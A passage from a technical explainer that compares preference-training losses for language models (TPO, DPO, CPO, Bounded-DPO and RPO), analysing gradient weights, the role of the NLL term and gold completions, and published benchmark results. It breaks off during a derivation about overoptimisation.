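| −100 | 0.0073 | 137 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 200 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 372 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 0.00047 | 2,100 | 7.0 |
| 500 | 0.00007 | 15,000 | 50 |

With an averaged NLL, the preference loss has more weight than the gold term until the gap reaches about 69, after which the gold term has more. With a summed NLL, the gold term has far more weight throughout.

But the shift is slow at such a small β. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, DPO widened the gap between chosen and rejected replies by 14.45. If the gap started at zero, a change of that size would lower TPO's preference weight only from 0.0050 to 0.0046. Long answers can differ by much more, but for many pairs the weight probably stays close to its initial value throughout a short run. The preference loss then pushes on both completions with almost constant strength, whereas a larger β would weaken the push once the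 ranking is right.

Even with a constant α, the gold push weakens as the model learns the gold tokens, because the factor $1 - p$ shrinks. Once the model has memorised a gold completion, the push from that completion disappears whatever α is. If the model instead matches the general distribution of good answers, individual completions still produce a push, but the pushes from different examples largely cancel.

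### Too little imitation, or too much

Cho and colleagues examine the balance between DPO and an added NLL term on the chosen completion. In the gradient of the combined loss, the chosen completion has a total weight of $\beta\sigma(\cdot) + \alpha$. The DPO part, $\beta\sigma(\cdot)$, shrinks during training, while $\alpha$ stays constant. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, they calculate that the NLL term contributes at least ten times as much to the chosen completion's gradient as DPO does. They conclude that an $\alpha$ large enough to fix DPO's flaw also makes the NLL term dominate, which pulls the model away from the reference model and risks overfitting.

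The factor of ten holds only if the NLL is summed over tokens. If the software averages it over a 300-token answer, the NLL term starts with a weight of 0.0033 against DPO's 0.05. Its weight becomes larger than DPO's only after the difference in log-probability between the two completions has shifted by about 34.

Cho and colleagues show the effect of α by redrawing the loss plot described earlier with the NLL term added. At α = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the plots look much like DPO's, with the lowest loss where the rejected probability is near zero. At α = 1, descending the slope also leads towards a high chosen probability. At α = 10, the loss depends almost entirely on the chosen probability.

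A calculation with β = 0.1 shows where the change occurs. Cutting the rejected probability from 0.1 to one in a million lowers the DPO loss by 0.42. Raising the chosen probability from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the DPO loss by only 0.03, but it also lowers the NLL term by 0.69α. At α = 0.1 that is 0.07, so cutting the rejected probability still reduces the combined loss much more. At α = 1 it is 0.69, which exceeds the 0.42 from cutting the rejected probability, and at α = 10 it is 6.9.

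The plots show that α changes how steep the loss is, but for a single prompt, every positive α puts the minimum in the same place, where the chosen completion has probability 1 and the rejected one has probability 0. Cho and colleagues prove that their own method has that minimum too. In a real network, the steepness does affect the result, because the network has to fit thousands of prompts with shared parameters in limited time.

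They found some evidence of this when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of a version of UltraFeedback. DPO alone lowered the log-probabilities of both completions. With an NLL term at α = 1, the chosen completion's probability moved towards 100 per cent and the rejected one's towards zero, and the model ended far from the reference model. But 100 passes over a small dataset at a high learning rate strongly encourage memorisation, and preference training normally makes only a few passes. The run shows where the loss leads over long training and probably exaggerates its effect in ordinary use.

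#### Bounding the rejected completion instead

Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, leaves out the NLL term and changes how the loss treats the rejected completion. In place of the model's probability for $y_l$ it uses a mixture of the trained model and the reference model:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

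With λ = 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.1, the mixture cannot drop below 0.05. Reducing the rejected completion's probability to zero therefore improves the ratio by a factor of two, and any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the chosen completion's probability. Cho and colleagues also prove that, for a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the chosen completion keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability, which is half in this example.

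In long completions this bound takes effect early. The gradient multiplies the push on the rejected completion by $\lambda\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}$, which starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 once the completion's log-probability has dropped by 3. For a 300-token answer, each token's probability need only fall by about 1 per cent for this to happen. From then on, Bounded-DPO mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen completion, with a weight that fades as the loss falls. It is therefore closer to an NLL term than it looks from its formula, and the NLL of the chosen completions did fall during the paper's run.

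All the preference-trained models below started from an SFT model. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with NLL term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The NLL term raised instruction-following scores by less than one point and lowered the mathematics score by half a point. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small could be noise. Bounded-DPO's consistent lead is better evidence that raising α isn't the only way to restrain the push against rejected completions. That method needs a reference model, however, so TPO could not adopt it without giving up one of its main savings.

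### If every probability could move freely

The three-answer example in the previous section added an NLL term on the chosen answer, so imitation and preference favoured the same answer. TPO's gold completion is normally a different answer from the chosen one, and this changes the role of the pair. Suppose a model could set the probability of each answer to a prompt independently, except that they must sum to one. Writing $g$, $w$ and $l$ for the probabilities of the gold, chosen and rejected completions, the loss is

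$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{l}{w}\right)^{\beta}\right) - \alpha \log g$$

With β = 0.01 and α = 1, some values are:

| Gold | Chosen | Rejected | Preference loss | NLL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 4.61 | 5.28 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 0.999999 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁰⁶ | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

The total approaches zero as the gold completion takes all the probability and the rejected completion becomes far less likely than the chosen one, so that $l/w$ also approaches zero. The total never reaches zero, because $l/w$ is undefined when both probabilities are zero. Near the minimum, the preference loss only ranks two answers that the model would almost never give. A model trained on the gold completion alone would behave the same way.

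The chosen completion can even lose probability during training, without any of the representation effects that Razin and colleagues describe. If each answer has its own logit, a gradient step changes the chosen completion's logit in proportion to $k - \alpha w$. At a probability of 0.30 this is 0.005 − 0.30, so the logit falls. It rises only while the chosen completion's probability is below about half a per cent. This is a benign form of likelihood displacement, because the probability moves to a better answer. Long completions compete less directly, because each starts with a probability close to zero and they compete mainly at the token where their texts diverge.

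Saeidi and colleagues state in an appendix that the two parts of their loss partly conflict. If each answer's probability could be set freely, there would be no conflict, because both parts could get arbitrarily close to their minima at the same time. A conflict can arise only because a network uses the same parameters for many answers and prompts, or because training stops early. The same two causes are the only reasons the preference pair can improve a model that is also learning the gold completion.

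### What shared parameters add

Write $v_{\mathrm{gold}}$, $v_w$ and $v_l$ for the gradients of the three completions' log-probabilities, that is, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. After one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the chosen completion's log-probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big[\alpha\, v_{\mathrm{gold}} \cdot v_w + k\,(\lVert v_w \rVert^2 - v_l \cdot v_w)\big]$$

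The term multiplied by $k$ is the effect of the preference pair. It is negative when the rejected completion's gradient overlaps with the chosen one's by more than $\lVert v_w \rVert^2$, and in that case DPO-style training lowers the chosen completion's likelihood. The term multiplied by α is the help that the chosen completion gets from imitating a different answer, the gold completion, and it depends on how much the gradients of the two answers overlap.

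With $\lVert v_w \rVert^2 = 1$, $v_l \cdot v_w = 1.2$, $v_{\mathrm{gold}} \cdot v_w = 0.3$ and $k = 0.005$, the preference pair alone changes the chosen completion's log-probability by −0.001η. At α = 1, an averaged NLL adds 0.0033 × 0.3η ≈ 0.001η, which cancels the fall, while a summed NLL adds 0.3η, about 300 times the size of the fall. If $v_{\mathrm{gold}} \cdot v_w$ were 0, the NLL term would not raise the chosen completion's log-probability at any α.

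The gold term raises the probability of rejected completions for the same reason. If a rejected answer shares the gold one's format and much of its content, imitation makes it more likely, and the preference loss has to push down the features that distinguish it from the gold one. This is a reasonable division of labour, in which the model learns what good answers have in common from the gold term and how better answers differ from worse ones from the pair. Whether training achieves this depends on the overlaps, which vary between datasets and which neither α nor β controls.

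### α as a price

Another way to understand α comes from constrained optimisation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, consider minimising the DPO loss on the condition that the chosen completion's average log-probability stays above some floor $c$. The standard method for such problems moves the condition into the objective and multiplies it by a price:

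$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}} + c\big)$$

The constant $c$ does not affect the gradient, so dropping it leaves DPO with an NLL term. Substituting TPO's preference loss and gold completion gives the TPO loss. Under this interpretation, the preference loss is the objective, and α is the penalty for each unit of log-probability that the target completion loses.

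The choice between summing and averaging the NLL over tokens strongly affects how far the gold completion's probability can fall without raising the combined loss. A pair with equal log-probabilities has a preference loss of 0.69, so perfecting the ranking can lower the loss by at most 0.69. With α = 1 and a summed NLL, that reduction offsets a drop of 0.69 in the gold completion's log-probability, which halves the probability of the whole answer. With an averaged NLL, it offsets the same drop on every token, so the probability of each of the 300 tokens could halve.

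Wang and colleagues' experiment with random numbers shows that a small NLL coefficient can be enough. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to pick integers evenly from a given range, using groups of evenly spread numbers as the chosen examples and uneven groups as the rejected ones. They report, without giving figures, that the model tended to produce numbers outside the range unless they added an NLL term. This resembles the three-answer example, since comparing two groups of valid numbers doesn't directly constrain invalid ones. For their multi-sample version of DPO, with β = 0.01, the NLL coefficient was only 0.001, a fifth of the initial preference weight. The answers were single numbers, so summing and averaging differ little here. In a later experiment on story-writing, they set the coefficient to zero for their DPO runs, so they evidently didn't consider the term necessary everywhere.

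A fixed α does not enforce a floor, however. To enforce a particular $c$, training would have to raise α whenever the log-probability dropped below the floor and reduce it to zero once the condition held with a margin. With a constant α, the likelihood term keeps pushing the log-probability up in both cases, and the log-probability settles where the two parts of the loss balance. A developer who wants a floor has to measure the gold completion's log-probability during training. Hugging Face's documentation for TPO lists separate log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected completions among its logged metrics, but none for the gold completion.

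Saeidi and colleagues use a related argument to show that the TPO solution is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model improves one part of the loss without worsening the other. This is true of an exact minimum, but it is a weak guarantee because every positive α gives a Pareto-optimal solution, even values so large that the preference pairs hardly matter. The result therefore doesn't help in choosing α.

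### An anchor to the gold data

The NLL term also has an interpretation as a distance between distributions. Let $p_{\mathrm{gold}}$ be the distribution from which the gold completions come. Then

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_{\mathrm{gold}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{gold}}}\,[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] - \mathcal{H}(p_{\mathrm{gold}})$$

The expectation on the right is the NLL. The entropy of the gold data doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the NLL lowers this divergence, called the forward KL, by the same amount. Cho and colleagues use this to explain why the NLL term protects DPO against drifting towards answers outside the data.

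RLHF's penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own completions and compares them with the reference model. Forward and reverse KL penalise different mistakes. Suppose good writers give each of two answers half the time. A model that gives each answer with probability 0.4 and produces nonsense with probability 0.2 has a forward KL of 0.22. A model that always gives the first answer has an infinite forward KL, because it rules out the second. Measured against the same writers, the reverse KL is infinite for the model that produces nonsense and only 0.69 for the repetitive one. An NLL term is therefore good at keeping good answers available but less good at eliminating particular bad ones, whose probability it lowers only because probabilities must sum to one. The preference loss pushes against specific bad answers, but only those in the dataset.

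The reverse KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, while the NLL term draws it towards the gold data, so removing the reference model and adding the gold term changes what the model is pulled towards. Cho and colleagues count movement away from the reference model as a defect. This makes sense when that model is already a competent assistant, but one-stage training is meant to move a base model away from its starting point.

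The SFT stage minimises the same forward KL. At any point in training, the gold term's gradient is exactly α times the gradient that SFT would produce on the same completion. This is the best theoretical support for the statement in Hugging Face's documentation that the term "replaces the standalone SFT stage". But the step sizes differ. Saeidi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with TPO at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Wang and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ to fine-tune the same base model in a conventional SFT stage, and lowered the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁶ only for the preference training that followed. Under AdamW the learning rate largely determines how far each step moves the parameters, so a TPO step moves them roughly a fortieth as far as a step in that SFT stage, even if both point in the same direction.

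## Gold completion versus chosen completion

An NLL term trains the model to imitate a given text. TPO uses a separate gold completion for this, while Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a method from machine translation, uses the chosen completion, which then appears twice in the loss. If $y_{\mathrm{gold}} = y_w$ and α = 1, TPO's loss is exactly CPO's loss. The case for TPO over CPO therefore depends largely on the separate gold completion, which requires a developer to collect a third ranked answer for every prompt.

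### Why CPO has an NLL term

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid the memory and time that DPO spends on its reference model. They considered replacing the usual reference, the starting model, with an ideal one, $\pi_w$, whose outputs follow the distribution of the preferred translations. No such model is available, but they prove that DPO's loss with this reference is at most the reference-free loss plus a constant. Minimising the reference-free loss therefore minimises an upper bound on the ideal loss.

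The reference-free loss does not keep the model near good translations, so they added a condition:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_w(y_w \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] < \epsilon$$

This is the forward KL again, so the condition becomes an NLL term on the chosen translation, with a weight of 1 in CPO. The term's stated purpose is to stop the model from drifting away from the preferred data.

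To build their training data, Xu and colleagues started with three translations of each sentence: a human reference, one by GPT-4, and one by ALMA, the 13-billion-parameter translation model they were going to train. Two scoring models rated all three without comparing them to a reference. Xu and colleagues used the highest-rated translation as the chosen completion and the lowest-rated as the rejected one, and discarded the third. The table shows average scores from KIWI-XXL, one of the two scoring models.

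| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

For translation from English, SFT alone and DPO alone both made ALMA slightly worse on KIWI-XXL, while CPO improved it by three points. This gain is probably not just an effect of using KIWI-XXL to help select the training data, because SFT and DPO used the same data and did not improve the score. Bilingual raters also scored ALMA's translations of 400 Chinese-to-English examples higher after CPO, at 5.16 out of 6 compared with 4.86 before. This is good evidence that imitating the chosen completion can help. It does not show whether doing so can replace a separate SFT stage, because ALMA had already been fine-tuned on human translations.

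### The optimisation-conflict argument

Saeidi and colleagues report that the chosen completion's likelihood fell during CPO training, although the NLL term was meant to raise it. They call this "optimization conflict" and claim that TPO resolves it. According to their appendix, the conflict is strongest when the gold and chosen completions are similar, because one part of the loss maximises the log-probability while the other minimises it.

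This explanation is wrong about the preference loss. If the chosen completion is also the text to imitate, both parts of the loss push it up. In the notation of the previous section, one small step of CPO changes its log-probability by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big[(\alpha + k)\,\lVert v_w \rVert^2 - k\, v_l \cdot v_w\big]$$

This is negative only if the overlap with the rejected completion exceeds $(1 + \alpha/k)\lVert v_w \rVert^2$. With β = 0.1, the value that Xu and colleagues used, $k$ starts at about 0.05. If the software averages the NLL over a 300-token answer, the overlap needs to be only 1.07 times $\lVert v_w \rVert^2$, compared with 1 for the preference loss alone. With a summed NLL it would have to be 21 times. So the fall under CPO may simply mean that the NLL term was too weak, in which case a larger α would fix it. (Updates on other prompts can also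 lower the chosen completion's probability, and this formula leaves them out.)

Applying the NLL term to a gold completion that differs from the chosen one usually gives the chosen completion less support. The table extends the previous section's numerical example, with an averaged NLL and the assumptions that $\lVert v_{\mathrm{gold}} \rVert^2 = 1$ and $v_{\mathrm{gold}} \cdot v_l = 0.35$, slightly more than the 0.3 for $v_{\mathrm{gold}} \cdot v_w$. The entries are changes in log-probability, in thousandths of η.

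| Loss | Chosen completion | Gold completion |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | −1.0 | −0.25 |
| With NLL on the chosen completion (CPO) | +2.3 | +0.75 |
| With NLL on the gold completion (TPO) | 0 | +3.1 |

The preference pair disturbs the gold completion less than the chosen one here, because the gold completion overlaps about equally with the chosen and rejected completions, and the two effects nearly cancel. Using a separate gold completion therefore protects that completion but leaves the chosen one more exposed to losing probability. This may be worthwhile, because a developer presumably cares more about the best answer than the second-best. But TPO is poorly suited to fixing CPO if the complaint is that the chosen completion loses probability.

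The measurements in the TPO paper don't settle the matter. Saeidi and colleagues found that on held-out pairs, the chosen completion's average likelihood was higher after TPO training on larger datasets, and that it grew less with SimPO, another reference-free method. SimPO has no NLL term, so this result doesn't compare imitating the gold completion with imitating the chosen one. In TPO-L, raising the margin γ up to 5.4 lowered the chosen completion's average likelihood, and only larger margins raised it. Training on a separate gold completion evidently does not always keep the chosen completion's likelihood from falling.

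### Gold and chosen completions of equal quality

In the usual TPO dataset, GPT-4 scores the gold completion half a point above the chosen one, and the chosen one half a point above the rejected one. To test whether the gap between gold and chosen matters, Saeidi and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B base model on 10,000 examples in which those two completions had the same score and the rejected one scored half a point lower.

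| Benchmark | Gold scores higher than chosen | Gold and chosen score the same |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.2 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| MT-Bench (chat, graded out of 10) | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate on technical prompts) | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| MixEval-Hard (hard queries with known answers) | 31.2 | 32.0 |

The GSM8K difference is about nine questions out of 1,319, well within chance variation. The gold completion apparently doesn't need to be better than the chosen one.

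Saeidi and colleagues go further and conclude that using two distinct texts "yields significantly better performance" than using one text for both roles. The experiment can't show this, because both runs used distinct texts. Their CPO model scored only 32.8 on GSM8K with 10,000 examples, but it had gone through SFT on the gold completions before CPO on the other two. It therefore differs from the TPO model in both the number of training stages and the text used in its NLL term.

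The missing run would train the same base model in one stage on the equal-score data, with the NLL term on the chosen completion. Since the gold and chosen completions have the same score in that data, a difference in results would be hard to attribute to quality and would probably come from using a gold completion that is separate from the preference pair.

### Second-, third- and fourth-ranked completions

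An experiment by Saeidi and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct comes closer to comparing the two designs. They used 60,000 prompts, each with five answers ranked by a reward model. TPO used the top answer as the gold completion and the bottom one as the rejected completion, and they tried each of the second, third and fourth answers as the chosen completion. The other methods trained on the top and bottom answers, so CPO's likelihood term applied to the same answer as TPO's, but CPO also used that answer as the chosen completion.

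| Method | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.5 | 43.7 | 7.7 | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| CPO | 67.8 | 42.6 | 7.9 | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| TPO, second-ranked as chosen | 77.2 | 44.4 | 8.2 | 42.0 | 40.4 |
| TPO, third-ranked as chosen | 77.8 | 43.8 | 8.2 | 42.4 | 41.9 |
| TPO, fourth-ranked as chosen | 78.2 | 43.4 | 8.1 | 38.9 | 38.6 |

With the second-ranked answer as the chosen completion, TPO beats CPO by 6.4 points on Arena-Hard and loses by 0.9 on MixEval-Hard. But the CPO model came ready-made from the SimPO project, and CPO's standard formula gives the NLL term a weight of 1, whereas TPO used α = 0.05 here. The lower weight could explain the Arena-Hard lead just as well as the use of a separate gold completion could.

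Saeidi and colleagues consider the third-ranked answer the best choice, perhaps because it makes training less sensitive to errors in the ranking. Its 0.4-point lead over the second-ranked answer on Arena-Hard is weak evidence, since dividing the same batch of 256 examples differently during training changed the second-ranked version's score by 1.4 points. When they repeated the experiment with a Mistral instruct model, the fourth-ranked answer did best on both Arena-Hard and MixEval-Hard.

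TPO's lead of about 23 points over DPO on GSM8K is the most striking result in the table, but also the least trustworthy. Saeidi and colleagues took the competing methods' GSM8K scores from the SimPO paper instead of running the test themselves. Such scores depend on the prompt format, the worked examples and how the software extracts the final answer. In one of Saeidi and colleagues' own tests, changing only the chat template raised a TPO-trained Mistral model's score from 40.6 to 43.2.

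An appendix also lists different GSM8K scores for several of the same competing methods. DPO scores 49.8 there instead of 54.5, and KTO, which learns from individually rated answers, scores 57.0 instead of 66.4. On the Mistral instruct model, where the competing methods' scores also came from the SimPO paper, DPO scored 40.3 and TPO scored between 40.6 and 42.5. TPO may well preserve mathematical ability better than DPO on Llama-3, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

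### A text to imitate has to be better than the model

Training a model to imitate text improves it only if the text is better than what the model already writes, whereas a preference pair only needs a chosen completion that is better than the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using the number of bold headings in an answer as a toy measure of quality. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in several ways and counted the headings in its answers.

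| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Both the chosen and rejected answers had fewer headings than the model's usual six, but the chosen answer had more than the rejected one. DPO therefore pushed the model to use more headings, until nearly every word became one. SFT on the chosen answers alone moved the model the wrong way, towards fewer headings.

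The same thing happened with real quality differences. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to remove every answer from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

On data like this, CPO's NLL term would pull the model towards answers worse than its own. Geng and colleagues didn't train with a combined loss, so their study doesn't show how much harm a small α would do. But their result gives a better reason for a separate gold completion than the conflict argument does. The preference pair needs a clear difference between its two answers, the imitated text needs to be of high quality, and one chosen completion may not meet both needs. A developer could combine a strong gold completion with a pair of weak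 answers that differ in an instructive way. TPO's experiments didn't test this, since all three texts came from the same pool of ranked answers.

Geng and colleagues also tested how good the training answers must be for each method to help. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already been through SFT, and generated answers with Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. SFT helped only if the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu, and stronger sources helped more. DPO's gains levelled off once the chosen answers were about as good as Tülu's own. Tülu gained more from DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen ones than from SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers. However, Tülu's earlier SFT had used strong sources such as GPT-4o, which may have left little for more SFT to add.

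By contrast, almost any competent answer is better than what a base model would write. Gold completions therefore need to be much better when training starts from an instruct model than when it starts from a base model, the setting where TPO is supposed to replace SFT.

DPO made Tülu worse on two of the 21 datasets that Geng and colleagues built. In these two, the chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The log-likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO taught Tülu to avoid answers much better than its own. An NLL term on the chosen answer seems well suited here, since that answer is worth imitating and DPO alone makes it less likely, but they did not test one.

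### "Gold" is often a relative label

A completion isn't gold just because a human wrote it. KIWI-XXL scored translations into English above the human references 73 per cent of the time for ALMA and 79 per cent for GPT-4. For translations from English, the figures were 42 and 49 per cent. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the human translator left the abbreviation "CEP" unexplained, while GPT-4 gave the full name of Haiti's electoral council. Scoring each candidate is safer than choosing by source, although the choice then depends on the scorer.

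In TPO's base-model experiments, the gold completion is the available UltraFeedback answer that GPT-4 judged best, so if all the answers to a prompt are mediocre, the model learns to imitate a mediocre one.

Training on a target doesn't guarantee a gain, even when the target is at least as good as the model's own answer. In the CPO experiment, ALMA's translation was one of the three candidates, so nearly all of the chosen translations had scored at least as well as it did. SFT on the chosen translations still slightly lowered the scores for translation from English.

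### On-policy and off-policy targets

A target can come from the model in training (on-policy) or from another model or a person (off-policy). Imitating the model's own random samples teaches it nothing on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Selecting the best of several answers can produce targets far better than the model's average answer, provided the judge is reliable. If a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, at least one of five attempts will be correct 83 per cent of the time. The instruct-model experiment with TPO worked roughly like this, except that, according to the paper, the five answers came from a model related to the one being trained.

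Fine-tuning a model on its own answers achieves little if those answers haven't been selected for quality. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most likely answers, and its benchmark average fell from 63.9 to 62.7. When they used DPO instead, with the same answers as the chosen completions and a smaller model's answers as the rejected ones, the average rose to 64.3. A model's own unselected answers can therefore help as chosen completions even when fine-tuning on them as gold completions does not.

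Off-policy targets can teach a model things it would never produce itself. But the NLL term pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, and many of those reflect another writer's habits of wording rather than quality. In the CPO experiments, a mixture of sources worked better. Removing ALMA's own translations from the candidates clearly hurt translation from English, and removing GPT-4's hurt translation into English. Each removal changed both the preferred and the rejected translations, so the results don't isolate the effect of changing the text the model imitates.

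The clearest evidence against judging a target by how well the model learns it comes from speech generation. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained two speech generators, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, to prefer expert speech to their own. The expert speech was either a human recording or the output of a stronger synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS. The preference losses included DPO and APO-zero, which scores the chosen and rejected outputs separately. The word error rate is the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, so lower is better.

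| Model and expert | Loss | Change in expert log-likelihood per token | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, human | DPO | −0.348 | 3.87 → 4.59 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | DPO | −0.318 | 3.87 → 3.27 |
| GPT-SoVITS, human | APO-zero | +0.138 | 9.50 → 11.78 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | APO-zero | +0.235 | 9.50 → 6.73 |

In these four runs, the choice of expert predicts the result, but the direction of the likelihood change does not. One likely reason is that the human recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility when Vu and colleagues converted them into CosyVoice's speech tokens, while speech from Qwen3-TTS kept most of its advantage. Text needs no such conversion, so that part of the finding may not apply to text models. Also, none of these losses includes a separate NLL term, and the figures are single measurements.

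Vu and colleagues also tried targets that were partly on-policy. In the first epoch, the chosen output began with the expert's tokens and CosyVoice completed it. The second epoch used the full expert output as the chosen output, with newly generated rejected outputs. With human recordings and DPO, this reduced the final error rate from 4.59 to 4.26, which was still worse than no training. With Qwen3-TTS, it raised the rate from 3.27 to 4.27. Most of that increase came in the second epoch, when the targets, the rejected outputs and the optimiser's state all changed at once, so it isn't evidence against the mixed targets.

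When one-stage training starts from a base model, the gold completions have to come from people or other models, at least until the model has learned to answer. Selecting them from the model's own outputs works only if some of those outputs are good answers, and a base model produces few good answers.

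## The argument that imitation guards against overoptimisation

Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that imitation, through an added NLL term, protects a model against overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward estimated from the data while the answers get worse. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), is DPO plus this NLL term. Unlike TPO's gold term, RPO's NLL term follows from the method's derivation.

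### Rewards for answers nobody has compared

Any reward learned from preference pairs is an estimate, and it is least reliable for answers unlike those in the data. A model trained to maximise the estimate drifts towards answers whose reward is overestimated. Judging the model's new answers would expose these errors, but DPO normally trains on a fixed dataset. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

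DPO's implicit reward can be wrong in the same way. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several chat models on UltraFeedback. With DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best model. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for a family of preference losses.

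Whether the estimate can be trusted depends on coverage, meaning how often the dataset contains the answers that a given model would produce. Huang and colleagues measure it with

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the dataset's answers. If a model always gives an answer that makes up 10 per cent of the data, $C^{\pi}$ is 10. If the answer makes up 0.1 per cent, $C^{\pi}$ is 1,000, and if it never appears, $C^{\pi}$ is infinite.

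Guarantees for plain DPO depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered model that training could produce, since training might favour any response whose reward is overestimated. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that DPO cannot avoid this dependence. Pessimistic methods, which penalise estimates based on little data, need the data to cover only the good model they are meant to match.

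### An adversary chooses the reward

Liu and colleagues build pessimism in by imagining an adversary. For each candidate model $\pi$, the adversary picks a reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well but makes $\pi$ look bad. The best model is the one that does best against its own adversary:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

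Here $y$ comes from the candidate model and $y'$ from a baseline distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$. The objective includes a baseline because comparisons only provide information about differences between rewards. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$, is the average negative log-probability of the observed choices under the Bradley-Terry model, so it is low when the reward fits the data. The coefficient η controls how much the adversary can worsen this fit to lower the candidate's score.

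Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 2 and the baseline always gives answer b. Judges preferred a to b in 75 of 100 comparisons, and nobody compared c with anything. With η = 0.05 and no KL penalty, the rewards are as follows.

| Answer the model always gives | Lead over b, best-fitting reward | Lead over b, adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | anything from −0.90 to 2 | −1.15 |

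A reward function that gave c a score of 2 would fit the data perfectly but mislead the model into choosing c. The adversary can lower c's reward to zero without worsening the fit, but it can't reduce a's lead much, because 75 judgements support that lead. The model therefore chooses a. The baseline answer is the safe option, since its lead is zero under every reward function, and the model should depart from it only where the comparisons justify it.

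### From the adversary to an NLL term

This objective looks impossible to train on, since every candidate model needs its own adversary. Liu and colleagues simplify it in three steps.

The first step is to swap the order of the two choices, so that the adversary picks one reward function and the model then responds to it. The swap is valid only under the conditions discussed below.

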